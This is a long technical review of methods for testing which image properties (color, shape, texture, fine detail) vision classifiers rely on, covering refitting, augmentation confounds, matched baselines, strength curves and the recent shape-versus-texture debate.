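The last layer of a typical classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features in the final hidden layer. Cai and colleagues propose retraining only this layer. Their procedure, KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune, classification head), alters 10% of the training images, freezes every hidden layer, trains the last layer for ten passes through those images, and tests the model on altered test images. It takes about a hundredth of the computing time of full retraining.

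They also fine-tuned all the layers on 20% of the training images, and fully retrained on the full training set. The table gives their results with a random 90% of the pixels deleted. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing scores about 10%.

| Network and dataset | Unaltered images | Last layer refitted | All layers fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | 99.0% | 32.9% | 56.0% | 78.6% |
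| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 19.1% | 42.2% | 63.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL-10 | 80.9% | 15.3% | 33.9% | 60.2% |

The refitted last layers recovered little of the class information that the retrained networks did, so most of it was lost in the hidden layers. This could be because the speckle disrupts the early filters or destroys the fine detail they respond to.

Refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 gave 13.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues had measured 0.5% for a frozen ResNet-50 and 63.5% for a retrained one at the same level of removal. The studies used separate networks and training schedules, but refitting the last layer evidently closes only a small part of the gap between frozen and retrained models.

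The scores rise from left to right in the table partly because the networks were free to change more, and partly because they had more data and more training. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests on patient data, retraining sometimes overtook the output correction only after longer training. A low score after brief fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all the layers reached only 42.2%, although the images held enough information for full retraining to reach 63.3%. Running the same refit on unaltered photographs, with the same number of images and passes, would give a useful reference point, since any loss there comes from the procedure itself.

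Refitting the last layer can also recover accuracy for a model that relied entirely on the missing property. Suppose Model A is part of a larger fruit classifier whose final hidden layer has one feature for color and one for roundness. Roundness helps it tell oranges from bananas, but the last layer uses only color to tell apples from pears. On gray copies, the color feature is the same for every fruit, so accuracy falls to 50%. Refitting can give weight to roundness and return accuracy to 90%.

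| Accuracy on gray copies | Model A (answers by color) | Model B (answers by shape, shifted by gray) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 50% | 50% |
| Output calibration | 50% | 90% |
| Last layer refitted | 90% | 90% |
| Retrained model | 90% | 90% |

Recovering accuracy by refitting the last layer therefore shows that information about the class survived in the hidden layers, though the original last layer may not have used it at all. In this example, output calibration separates the two models but refitting the last layer doesn't, because the refitted layer can use features that never influenced the original scores.

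Cai and colleagues prefer the restricted refit because it keeps the test focused on the original model and avoids full retraining, which could reorganize features the model didn't use. This is an advantage, since a new last layer can't create a feature the model lacks. But it can make the model use an existing feature for the first time, as Mummadi and colleagues' refitted scales did with shape.

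Full fine-tuning removes even that limit because it can change every filter. Its results are therefore open to nearly the same objections as those of retraining, although a network trained only briefly from its original weights probably keeps more of its old behavior.

### Practice during training

Besides comparing versions of one model, researchers compare different models, for example to find out whether CNNs or transformers depend more on texture. Differences in training recipe can distort these comparisons.

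Most modern training recipes use data augmentation, such as randomly turning some photographs gray, varying their colors (color jitter), blurring them, or blanking out a rectangle (cutout). A model trained on thousands of gray photographs will probably lose little accuracy on gray test images, whatever its architecture. Similarly, the ResNet-50 with modern training lost less accuracy to patch shuffling than its conventionally trained counterpart, perhaps because its training included more relevant augmentation.

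A model can get practice with altered images from a very large training set, without deliberate augmentation. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of two copies of a large CNN, ResNeXt-101, one trained only on ImageNet and the other trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. They scored both by mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. Re-estimation reduced the error of the ImageNet copy from 66.6% to 56.7%, but that of the Instagram copy only from 51.7% to 51.6%. The Instagram copy probably had no shift left to correct, because such a large collection already includes many blurry, dark and filtered pictures.

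The benefit of training on distorted images can be surprisingly narrow, though. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions, using photographs in 16 everyday categories. They also collected 82,880 answers from people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Each network beat the people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on.

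Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look almost the same to a person, but a network trained on either one did far worse on the other, with accuracy close to the 6.25% expected by chance.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all the distortions they had trained on but scored between 11% and 14% on the one left out, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise alone. A model trained with heavy augmentation can therefore still do badly on a new transformation, and a researcher can't judge how familiar a transformation is to a network by how it looks to a person.

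A training recipe can also include image alterations that its description doesn't mention. In the same experiments, the uniform noise was added to grayscale images reduced to 30% contrast, so a network trained on "noise" had also been trained on gray, low-contrast images.

### Matched baselines

A matched baseline is a second model trained with the same architecture, images, augmentation and training time as the first, except for one ingredient. The simplest version leaves out the transformation under test. For example, if one network is trained with random grayscale and the other without, the difference between their accuracy drops on gray images measures the effect of training with grayscale. Another version replaces the transformation with a different one of about equal strength. If both networks then behave alike, the effect came mostly from varied training in general, not from the particular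 property that the transformation removes.

Watanabe and colleagues' ordinary and color-augmented robot controllers come close to the simplest matched comparison. Singh and colleagues' flower networks are further from it because the version trained with random color changes also went through an extra phase of training.

The effect of longer training can easily be mistaken for an effect of the training images. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than networks trained on one distortion alone. But the networks trained on two distortions had 200 passes through the data, and the others had 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when given 200 passes, so they concluded that most of the gain may have come from the longer training.

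The earlier comparison by Mummadi and colleagues of edge maps with stylized photographs is a matched design that tests the common inference that stylized training makes networks more robust because it makes them prefer shape. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each set, then on the same set together with ordinary photographs, and all of the networks scored about 87% on ordinary test images. The table shows each network's choices on the 100 cue-conflict images and its average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

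| Training images (besides ordinary photographs) | Chose shape | Chose texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps preferred shape more than the one trained on stylized photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted images than even the network trained only on ordinary photographs. Styles copied from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, so the benefit of stylization doesn't depend on painted textures.

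The pattern held for a ResNet-50. The networks trained on stylized photographs and on the blend were almost equally accurate on corrupted images, at 78.2% and 78.1%, although the first chose the shape in 141 of 400 cue-conflict images and the second in only 102. The network trained on edge maps chose the shape in 164 but scored 52.2% on corrupted images, while the ordinary network scored 58.0%.

The training sets aren't perfectly matched. During the second stage of training, an error on an edge map counted only a hundredth as much as an error on a photograph, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Errors on stylized photographs counted in full. The network trained on stylized edge maps may therefore do worse than the one trained on stylized photographs simply because stylized images had less influence on its training. Even so, the results count against the idea that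 shape preference brings robustness, since the edge-map network acquired a strong preference for shape and still gained nothing on corrupted images.

The same experiments show how much a training recipe can change a measured preference. Mummadi and colleagues trained some networks with style randomization, which replaces the mean and standard deviation of each feature map with random values during training on ordinary photographs. This alters an image's style inside the network without changing its pixels. They then took 598 photographs that every network in the comparison classified correctly and shuffled the patches of each in a 4-by-4 grid. The ordinary ResNet-18 still recognized 67.2% of them, while the one trained with style randomization recognized 42.0%. On the 400 cue-conflict images, the ordinary network made 63 shape choices and the style-randomized one made 86.

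The two networks have the same architecture and use the same photographs, but they differ by 25 points in accuracy on shuffled images because of one training detail. A gap that large between a CNN and a transformer trained with different recipes could easily look like an effect of architecture.

### An augmented model is a different model

A matched baseline reveals little about why a particular classifier fails on gray photographs, because the baseline is a different classifier whose training included gray photographs. Retrained models have the same limitation. Training with random grayscale makes gray images familiar, but it also discourages the network from relying on color, which is missing from some of the training images. If the accuracy drop disappears, either effect could be responsible.

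The color-augmented robot controller often grasped the ball of the wrong color, which shows that the second effect can be large. Its success on gray frames is therefore not evidence that the ordinary controller ignored color.

Matched baselines are better suited to questions about architectures, datasets and training recipes. If networks trained with and without grayscale copies are equally accurate on color photographs, that architecture doesn't need color to reach that accuracy on that dataset, whether or not the original network relied on it. If a CNN and a transformer are both trained with the same grayscale copies, a difference in their accuracy drops can't be due to only one having been trained on gray photographs, though they may have learned different amounts from them.

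Controls that change a trained model least are more informative when the question is about that model, because they leave the weights under investigation unchanged. They still have to match the transformation, since re-estimated statistics can recover faint texture after a blur but not color after grayscale conversion.

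## Varying the strength and adding equally unfamiliar comparison images

Researchers can also improve the test images without retraining the model. They can apply a transformation at many strengths instead of one, and they can measure how much accuracy the model loses on comparison images that are about as unfamiliar as the altered ones but still contain the property under test.

### Reading the whole curve

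Grayscale conversion is easy to apply by degrees. A researcher mixes each color photograph with its gray copy:

mixed image = (1 − s) × color image + s × gray copy

The strength s runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (fully gray). Mixing keeps every pixel's luminance and shrinks all color differences by the same factor. As long as s is below 1, anyone who knows s can recover the original colors, apart from rounding errors. A loss of accuracy at s = 0.8 therefore can't be due to missing information.

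Low strengths are especially useful for measuring reliance, because photographs naturally vary in how vivid their colors are. If slightly weaker colors change a model's answers, the model relies on color by the definition given earlier.

Comparing models at only one strength can also be misleading. Maheshwari added random noise to the ImageNet validation images at increasing levels. Each level in the table is the upper limit of the noise's standard deviation, as a share of the full brightness range.

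| Noise level | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 52.9% | 35.6% | 21.9% | 12.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% | 62.9% | 53.1% | 42.6% | 32.4% |

The transformer leads by 2 points at the lowest noise level and by 21 points at 0.4, so the choice of level largely determines how different the two models appear.

The shape of the accuracy curve gives further clues. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a researcher filters photographs from ten classes to remove more and more fine detail. The filter cutoffs are in cycles per image, the number of times a light-dark pattern repeats across the picture. An image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles.

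| Finest detail kept (cycles per image) | 112 (all) | 56 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Model E | 90% | 63% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the cutoff of 14 would find that both models score 60% and might conclude that they depend equally on fine detail.

Model D's accuracy declines smoothly as the filter gets stronger, which suggests that the model uses detail between about 7 and 28 cycles and gradually loses it. But the images also become steadily less familiar, so sensitivity to unfamiliar input could produce the same curve. An average over thousands of photographs can also be smooth even if the model's answer to each one changes abruptly.

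Model E's accuracy collapses at the mildest setting, where the filter has removed so little that the photographs still look nearly normal. This suggests that the model is fragile, but it could also mean that the model relies on the detail that disappears first. A network like the one described earlier, which identifies cameras by faint traces in the image, might well fail at the first step for that reason.

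After the collapse, Model E's accuracy levels off near 60%. This is well above the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model can use other information, perhaps the coarse layout of the scene. With other transformations, a plateau can also mean that the transformation has stopped removing anything, as can happen with a bilateral filter once only strong edges remain.

### Subtracting the effect of a comparison image

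To find out why Model E collapses, a researcher needs to alter the images as much as the mildest filter does while keeping the finest detail. Suppose the filter changes pixel values by an average (root mean square) of 3% of the brightness range. The researcher adds a faint random pattern of the same average size to the original photographs, using only frequencies between 14 and 56 cycles. Because the Fourier transform treats each frequency separately, the detail above 56 cycles does not change as long as every pixel stays within the brightness limits.

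Suppose Model E scores 70% on these comparison images. The calculation is then:

drop on filtered images = 90 − 63 = 27 points

drop on comparison images = 90 − 70 = 20 points

difference = 27 − 20 = 7 points

The difference between the two drops equals the accuracy on the comparison images minus the accuracy on the filtered ones, because the accuracy on the original photographs cancels. An alteration of this size lowers Model E's accuracy by 20 points even when the finest detail is present. That leaves 7 points of the 27-point drop on the filtered images for reliance on that detail and for lost information. If the comparison images had lowered accuracy by only 2 points, 25 would remain, and reliance would be much more plausible.

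The subtraction is reliable only if the two kinds of image are equally unfamiliar to the model, and equal pixel error doesn't guarantee that, as the earlier results for mirror and upside-down flips suggest. The losses from unfamiliarity and from missing fine detail must also add together. If each would have been enough on its own to make the model misclassify a photograph, the subtraction attributes the error only to unfamiliarity, so it can understate the model's reliance on fine detail.

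Matching the alterations frequency by frequency is stricter than matching total pixel error, but it may still not be enough. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) created "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength at every frequency as the simulated fog in a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Training a network on this noise made it worse at classifying foggy photographs.

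| Fog strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The experiment was about training, but it shows that a network can respond very differently to two alterations with the same average spectrum. As a precaution, researchers can use several comparison alterations and report the whole range of differences. If the difference is large for all of them, it probably doesn't depend on how the researcher matched the images.

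### Measuring distance from the training set

A direct measure of unfamiliarity would make it easier to choose comparison images. Friedman and Chowers (2024) tested one in *Control+Shift*, using a generative model that turns lists of random numbers into realistic images. They trained classifiers on images made from one region of the possible random numbers, then tested them on images from regions that overlapped less and less with it. To people, the images still looked like ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

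Their measure is the average distance from each test image to its nearest neighbor in the training set:

distance = average over test images x of [ smallest d(x, y) over training images y ]

On the CIFAR-10 variants, the loss of accuracy was mostly a linear function of this distance. Data augmentation made the line less steep, but accuracy still fell by around 10%. Training on twice as many pictures from the same region made almost no difference, while training on pictures from all regions removed the loss, so the kind of picture evidently mattered more than the number.

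A researcher could use such a line to estimate how much of an accuracy drop comes from unfamiliarity. If the line predicts a loss of 10 points at a given distance, and accuracy on filtered images at that distance falls by 26, the other 16 points need a different explanation. But Friedman and Chowers measured the line only on realistic generated pictures, so it may not hold for gray or blurred photographs.

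The choice of d also matters, and the paper doesn't name the function it used. The most obvious choice, squared pixel difference, works badly for filtering. Split each image into coarse detail (c) and fine detail (f). The squared distance between a test image x and a training image y is then:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x_c − y_c‖² + ‖x_f − y_f‖²

Fine detail in two different photographs is mostly unrelated, so the last term is about ‖x_f‖² + ‖y_f‖². Deleting the test image's fine detail reduces that term to ‖y_f‖². This makes the filtered image closer than the original to the typical training image, so it would count as more familiar by this measure.

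Measuring distance in a network's hidden layers avoids that problem. But if the network is the model under test, the properties it relies on affect the distances most, so a large distance could again mean either reliance or unfamiliarity.

### Deleting chosen frequencies

Frequency filtering suits these methods because a researcher can set its strength exactly. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, applied two filters to CIFAR-10. Their radial mask deletes every wave pattern above a cutoff frequency and keeps the coarsest patterns, about 37% of the total. Their random mask deletes each pattern with a probability of 10%, regardless of frequency, and they use the same mask for every image. They chose the strengths so that people could still recognize the objects, but they support this with sample images rather than tests of human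 observers.

They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the error rates.

| Trained on | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on radial mask | Tested on random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Radial mask | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random mask | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

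For the radial mask, the drop of 18.2 points splits into an information gap of 1.9 and an adaptation gap of 16.3. The coarse patterns therefore contain nearly everything a network needs for this task. A deeper network, with 92 layers, gave similar results.

Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn superficial statistics of their training images instead of abstract concepts. Their results show that a network trained on ordinary images does badly when the frequency content changes. But the network may have done badly because it relied on the fine detail that filtering removed, or because the filtered images were unfamiliar. For example, a sharp frequency cutoff leaves faint ripples beside edges, and photographs rarely contain these.

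Jo and Bengio's random mask can serve as a rough comparison, although they didn't use it that way. They note that the energy of wave patterns in natural photographs falls roughly with the square of their frequency. By that rule, the radial mask deletes about 15% of the energy in an image's contrast and the random mask deletes 10% on average, so the two change the pixels by broadly similar amounts. The random mask lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 6.0 points. Subtracting that from the radial mask's 18.2-point drop leaves about 12 points that are better explained by reliance on fine detail than by a general difficulty with Fourier masks.

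This estimate is rough. A few coarse patterns hold much of an image's energy, so a single random mask could delete far more or less than 10% of that energy. The mask also differs between color channels, which can distort colors, and it deletes a tenth of the fine detail that the comparison is supposed to keep.

Jo and Bengio tested only one radius per dataset, so their results don't form a strength curve. On photographs of house numbers, a radial mask that kept only about 6% of the patterns lowered the same kind of network's accuracy by 6.4 points, far less than the milder mask did on CIFAR-10. The same cutoff can thus be drastic for one task and mild for another, and a curve for each dataset would make the datasets easier to compare.

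### Adding noise at one frequency

Yin and colleagues added a pattern to each image instead of deleting one. They built U, a single wave pattern with a norm of 1, and added it at a fixed size v:

altered image = original + r × v × U

The sign r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each color channel. Repeating this for every frequency gives a heat map of error rates, and every alteration in the map has the same pixel error. On ImageNet, v is 15.7, which corresponds to an average change of about 7% of the brightness range.

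An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to patterns at all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns reduced its accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Each pattern changes at most two of the 50,176 Fourier coefficients in a color channel, so the images lost practically no information and people could still recognize them easily. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring only fragility to unfamiliar input, and the accuracy drops are larger than many that researchers report as evidence of feature reliance.

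However, the same pixel error is more unusual at some frequencies than at others. Natural photographs have most of their energy in coarse patterns, so adding a coarse wave changes them relatively little, whereas a fine wave of the same size can be far stronger than anything at that frequency in the original. The heat map therefore reflects the statistics of photographs as well as the network's weaknesses. The worked example with Model E has the same problem, because a comparison pattern at 2 cycles might have barely reduced accuracy, while one at 50 cycles might have reduced it a great deal.

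In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy exceeded 30% on images that looked like blobs of color, and reached about 50% on images reduced to fine detail that was nearly invisible to people. Given these results, they find it unsurprising that ordinary models use such detail. The results show that the detail is informative, but a network trained only on that detail had to use it, so its accuracy doesn't show that ordinary networks do. A network trained behind a filter that kept only the coarsest 4% or so of the wave patterns scored 70.8% on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.2% for the unfiltered network. Coarse and fine detail are therefore largely redundant, and an ordinary network could rely on either.

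### Comparing networks with people

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical band masking to compare networks with people. This method adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and finds how much noise lowers accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, they take that band to be important for recognition.

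One study tested 14 people and 76 networks on photographs in 16 categories. It used gray versions with contrast reduced to 20% and added noise at four strengths in each of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). A bell curve fitted to the seven thresholds gave the center and width of the frequency range to which each person or network was sensitive.

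People were sensitive to noise in a frequency range one octave wide, centered on about 40 cycles per image. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise at coarse and fine frequencies that hardly affected people made networks fail. The gap is somewhat smaller when a curve is fitted to each person separately, as in the paper's appendix, which gives an average width of 1.43 octaves.

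Subramanian and colleagues tested part of the unfamiliarity by measuring accuracy on gray, low-contrast photographs without noise. They excluded 12 networks that scored below 50% and report very small losses for the rest. Removing color and lowering contrast therefore explain little of the difference between networks and people, but the noise may explain much more. A network can be sensitive to coarse noise because it uses coarse detail, or because it treats the noise as evidence for a wrong class, as ResNet-50 did with black patches when it predicted "crossword puzzle".

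Filtering out each band would be a useful second test. If a network fails when noise covers a band but does well when the band is removed, it probably doesn't need that band. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people, and they leave the comparison for future work.

The strength scale also has only four noise levels, so each threshold can take just five values. The fitted curves for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are identical, and finer steps might separate them.

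Networks with narrower frequency ranges tended to prefer shape over texture, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the range to match people's might make networks more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a version of this idea on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make a network fail. They estimated how much each network depended on a frequency band from the share of the attack's energy in that band.

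Among 11 networks, most of them trained to imitate recordings of human brain activity, robustness to attacks had a 0.98 correlation with dependence on the frequency band that people use. Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favor that band by scrambling the positions of wave patterns outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. This didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. A network's reliance on particular frequencies can therefore be a side effect of whatever makes it robust.

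Their measure has an advantage over masking because the altered images look almost the same as the originals. But an attack is a pattern designed to fool the network, and natural photographs are very unlikely to contain one, so images that look normal to people can still be outside the natural range.

### Models that cannot be retrained

Companies that sell access to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, usually keep the weights and training data private. Outside researchers can only submit images and read the answers. They cannot retrain the model or re-estimate its normalization statistics, and they can calibrate its outputs only if the service returns scores for the possible answers.

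*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that strength curves are still possible without changing a model's weights. The researchers tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which learned to match images with captions from LAION-2B, a very large web collection. The model's weights are public, but they left them unchanged and only blurred the test images. They measured shape bias and error consistency. Shape bias is the share of shape choices among answers that match either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. Error consistency is 1 if a model and a person make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts.

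Shape bias was 0.60 on unblurred images and rose steadily with blur. Error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 at a blur of 2.5 pixels, then fell as the blur got stronger. Unfamiliarity alone should add errors that people don't make, so up to that point the blur had some effect besides making the images unfamiliar.

Wolff and colleagues say that blurring forces the model to rely on shape. That is reasonable for blurred images, but it doesn't show what the model relies on when texture is present. They explain the better match with people by saying that the blur resembles the filtering in human vision when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. That is hard to reconcile with what Subramanian and colleagues found, because a blur of 2.5 pixels leaves only about 2% of the contrast at 40 cycles per image, the center of their frequency range for people. Their participants had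 unlimited time, which may explain some of the conflict. The blur may also have improved the match by bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's, since error consistency depends on accuracy.

Wolff and colleagues removed fine detail in two ways, by blurring the images and by shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again. Error consistency peaked at 0.37 with blurring and reached 0.35 with resizing. Since the two methods leave different artifacts, the similar results suggest that the missing detail caused most of the effect. The same comparison would work equally well with a commercial model.

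Wolff and colleagues also point out that Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail before the network processes it. An earlier study had attributed Imagen's human-like answers to its having learned to generate images, but Wolff and colleagues found that blurring alone gives OpenCLIP a similar shape bias. A commercial service may also resize images without disclosing it. A strength curve can help detect this. If filtering out everything above a certain frequency changes no answers, the service may already have discarded that detail, in which case the flat part of the curve is not evidence about the model's preferences.

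Vision-language models also allow a control that ordinary classifiers don't, because a researcher can ask several questions about the same altered image. To test whether a model uses color to name fruit, the researcher could ask it to name the fruit in a gray picture and to count the pieces. If the model counts correctly but names the fruit wrongly, it can apparently process gray images, and reliance on color becomes more likely. If it fails at both, it probably has trouble with gray images in general. The two questions need to be about equally hard, which the researcher can check by asking them about color copies.

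Some models also accept several images at once, so a researcher could include a few labeled gray examples in the request. Better answers would show that the gray image still contained usable information. But the model may have learned a new rule from the examples, just as a refitted last layer can start using a feature it did not use before.

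## The dispute over shape and texture reliance in 2025 and 2026

After Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with images whose shape and texture conflicted, many researchers considered it settled that CNNs trained on ImageNet favor texture over shape. In 2025 Burgert and colleagues challenged this view with transformation tests. In July 2026 Jiang and colleagues ran similar tests and got the opposite result. Both groups tested frozen models and had to compare accuracy drops from very different alterations, such as a blur and a rearranged grid.

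### Burgert and colleagues' experiment

A network that follows texture when texture and shape disagree may still need shape to recognize an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one property at a time. They chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and used five versions of each: the original, a 3-by-3 patch shuffle to disrupt what they call global shape, a 6-by-6 shuffle to disrupt local shape, a bilateral filter to disrupt texture, and a gray copy to remove color.

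Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of its five versions, so four people saw each version. The picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and a noise pattern then interrupted further visual processing. Participants clicked on one of 16 category names or on "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used icons for the categories, and Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons' outlines had biased people toward shape.

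They gave the same images to eight CNNs and four transformers. The table shows accuracy on the originals, then relative accuracy for each alteration. CLIP ViT is a transformer trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

| | Originals | Global shape (3×3) | Local shape (6×6) | Texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
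| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.0% | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6% | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias, and that modern training or newer architectures can greatly reduce the reliance on local shape. They suggest that the networks in the earlier experiment may have been responding to small shapes inside the transferred textures.

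People and CLIP both classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly after the 6-by-6 shuffle, so the shuffled images still contain enough information for that accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 fell from 95% to about 26%, and missing information can explain at most about a third of that loss. The rest could come from reliance on the arrangement of parts or from fragility. Burgert and colleagues didn't retrain any model on shuffled images to find out.

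The ranking of shape and texture also depends on the size of the grid. With the 3-by-3 shuffle, the basic ResNet-50 kept 0.832 of its accuracy, slightly more than the 0.795 it kept after bilateral filtering. That result alone would suggest that texture matters a little more than shape. Burgert and colleagues found in their own image measurements that the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Kim and colleagues also object that the tests don't fully account for low-level texture.

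### Overlap with training augmentation

Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their transformations may create artifacts, such as block edges, and that some resemble augmentations used to train the pretrained models. They give cutout as an example, but CutMix is closer to patch shuffling. It pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and splits the label between the two classes. The resulting image has straight seams and mismatched pieces, much like a shuffled photograph.

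The paper's appendix lists each model's training settings, so a rough comparison is possible. The table lists the eight CNNs in order of relative accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle.

| CNN | CutMix in training | Relative accuracy, 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | No | 0.217 |
| EfficientNet | No | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | No | 0.276 |
| EfficientNetV2 | No | 0.423 |
| ConvMixer | Yes | 0.437 |
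| ConvNeXt | Yes | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Yes | 0.618 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Yes | 0.647 |

Every CNN trained with CutMix did better than every CNN trained without it, but their training recipes also differ in many other ways. The modern ResNet-50, for example, trained for 600 passes through ImageNet and the basic one for 100. Still, the modern networks may have lost less accuracy because CutMix had made seams and misplaced pieces familiar to them. CutMix may also have taught them to recognize objects from separate parts, in which case they really do rely less on arrangement. Retraining the modern ResNet-50 without CutMix would show how much CutMix matters, but not which of these two effects it has.

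### Selected photographs and the whole of ImageNet

Most of the 800 photographs were the ones that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had classified most confidently. Burgert and colleagues added some by hand for three categories (airplane, knife and oven) that had too few. This selection probably favored the basic ResNet-50, which had the highest accuracy of all 12 models on the originals. On ImageNet as a whole, it scores 74.2%, compared with 80.4% for the version with modern training.

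Confidently classified photographs are also likely to contain several clues that are each enough to identify the object, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. The results on the full ImageNet validation set fit this explanation. Burgert and colleagues calculated relative accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes, and it averaged 0.24 after the 6-by-6 shuffle and 0.62 after the bilateral filter. The loss from shuffling was 76%, close to the 72% on the selected photographs, but the loss from filtering was 38%, almost double the roughly 20% on the selected photographs.

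Part of that increase must come from the finer classes. A blurred dog is still recognizable as a dog, but a classifier may need to see the coat to tell one breed from another. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes whose accuracy fell unusually far under texture filtering. Whatever the cause, 0.795 understates how much accuracy a ResNet-50 loses on its original task when the filter removes texture.

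Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than texture filtering did in 88.0% of classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes whose accuracy fell unusually little after shuffling, as one would expect of objects with a repeating pattern.

The classes whose accuracy fell unusually far in grayscale are harder to explain. They include sunglass, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tank suit, none of which has a typical color. The network may use the colors around them, such as skin or food. But ImageNet also has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and two for one-piece swimsuits. A small change in the image could switch the network's answer between two such classes, and the drop would then have little to do with color.

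### Everyday, medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. They always used a ResNet-50 with only cropping and mirroring as augmentation, and they measured relative accuracy corrected for guessing.

Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling. Medical networks lost more from grayscale than the others, except on chest X-rays, which are already gray. Aerial networks lost the most from texture filtering and also lost accuracy without color. Burgert and colleagues conclude that reliance depends on subject matter as well as architecture and training.

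Less reliance on shape is plausible for aerial images, since a wheat field has a texture but no characteristic outline. But the altered images probably also differ in how unfamiliar they are. An aerial photograph cut into squares and rearranged still looks something like a patchwork of fields and houses, while a rearranged cat looks like nothing in a set of pet photographs. The smaller loss on aerial images could therefore reflect less reliance on shape, more familiar test images, or both.

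Pretraining also changed the results. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on aerial images lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or color was removed than networks trained only on aerial images. They lost up to 7% more when shape was disrupted. Among networks trained on everyday photographs, pretrained ones also lost less accuracy from texture and color removal than those trained from scratch.

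Burgert and colleagues also tested pretrained networks on everyday photographs with two of three properties (shape, texture and color) removed. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only color remained. This agrees with their main result, but images with two alterations are probably even less familiar to the networks than images with one, and the bilateral filter leaves some texture in the "shape only" images.

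### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues argue that the accuracy drops for shape and texture aren't comparable, because each also reflects how much class information the transformation destroyed. A 2-pixel blur and a 6-by-6 shuffle have no common unit of strength, so a larger drop under shuffling may only mean that the shuffle destroyed more of that information.

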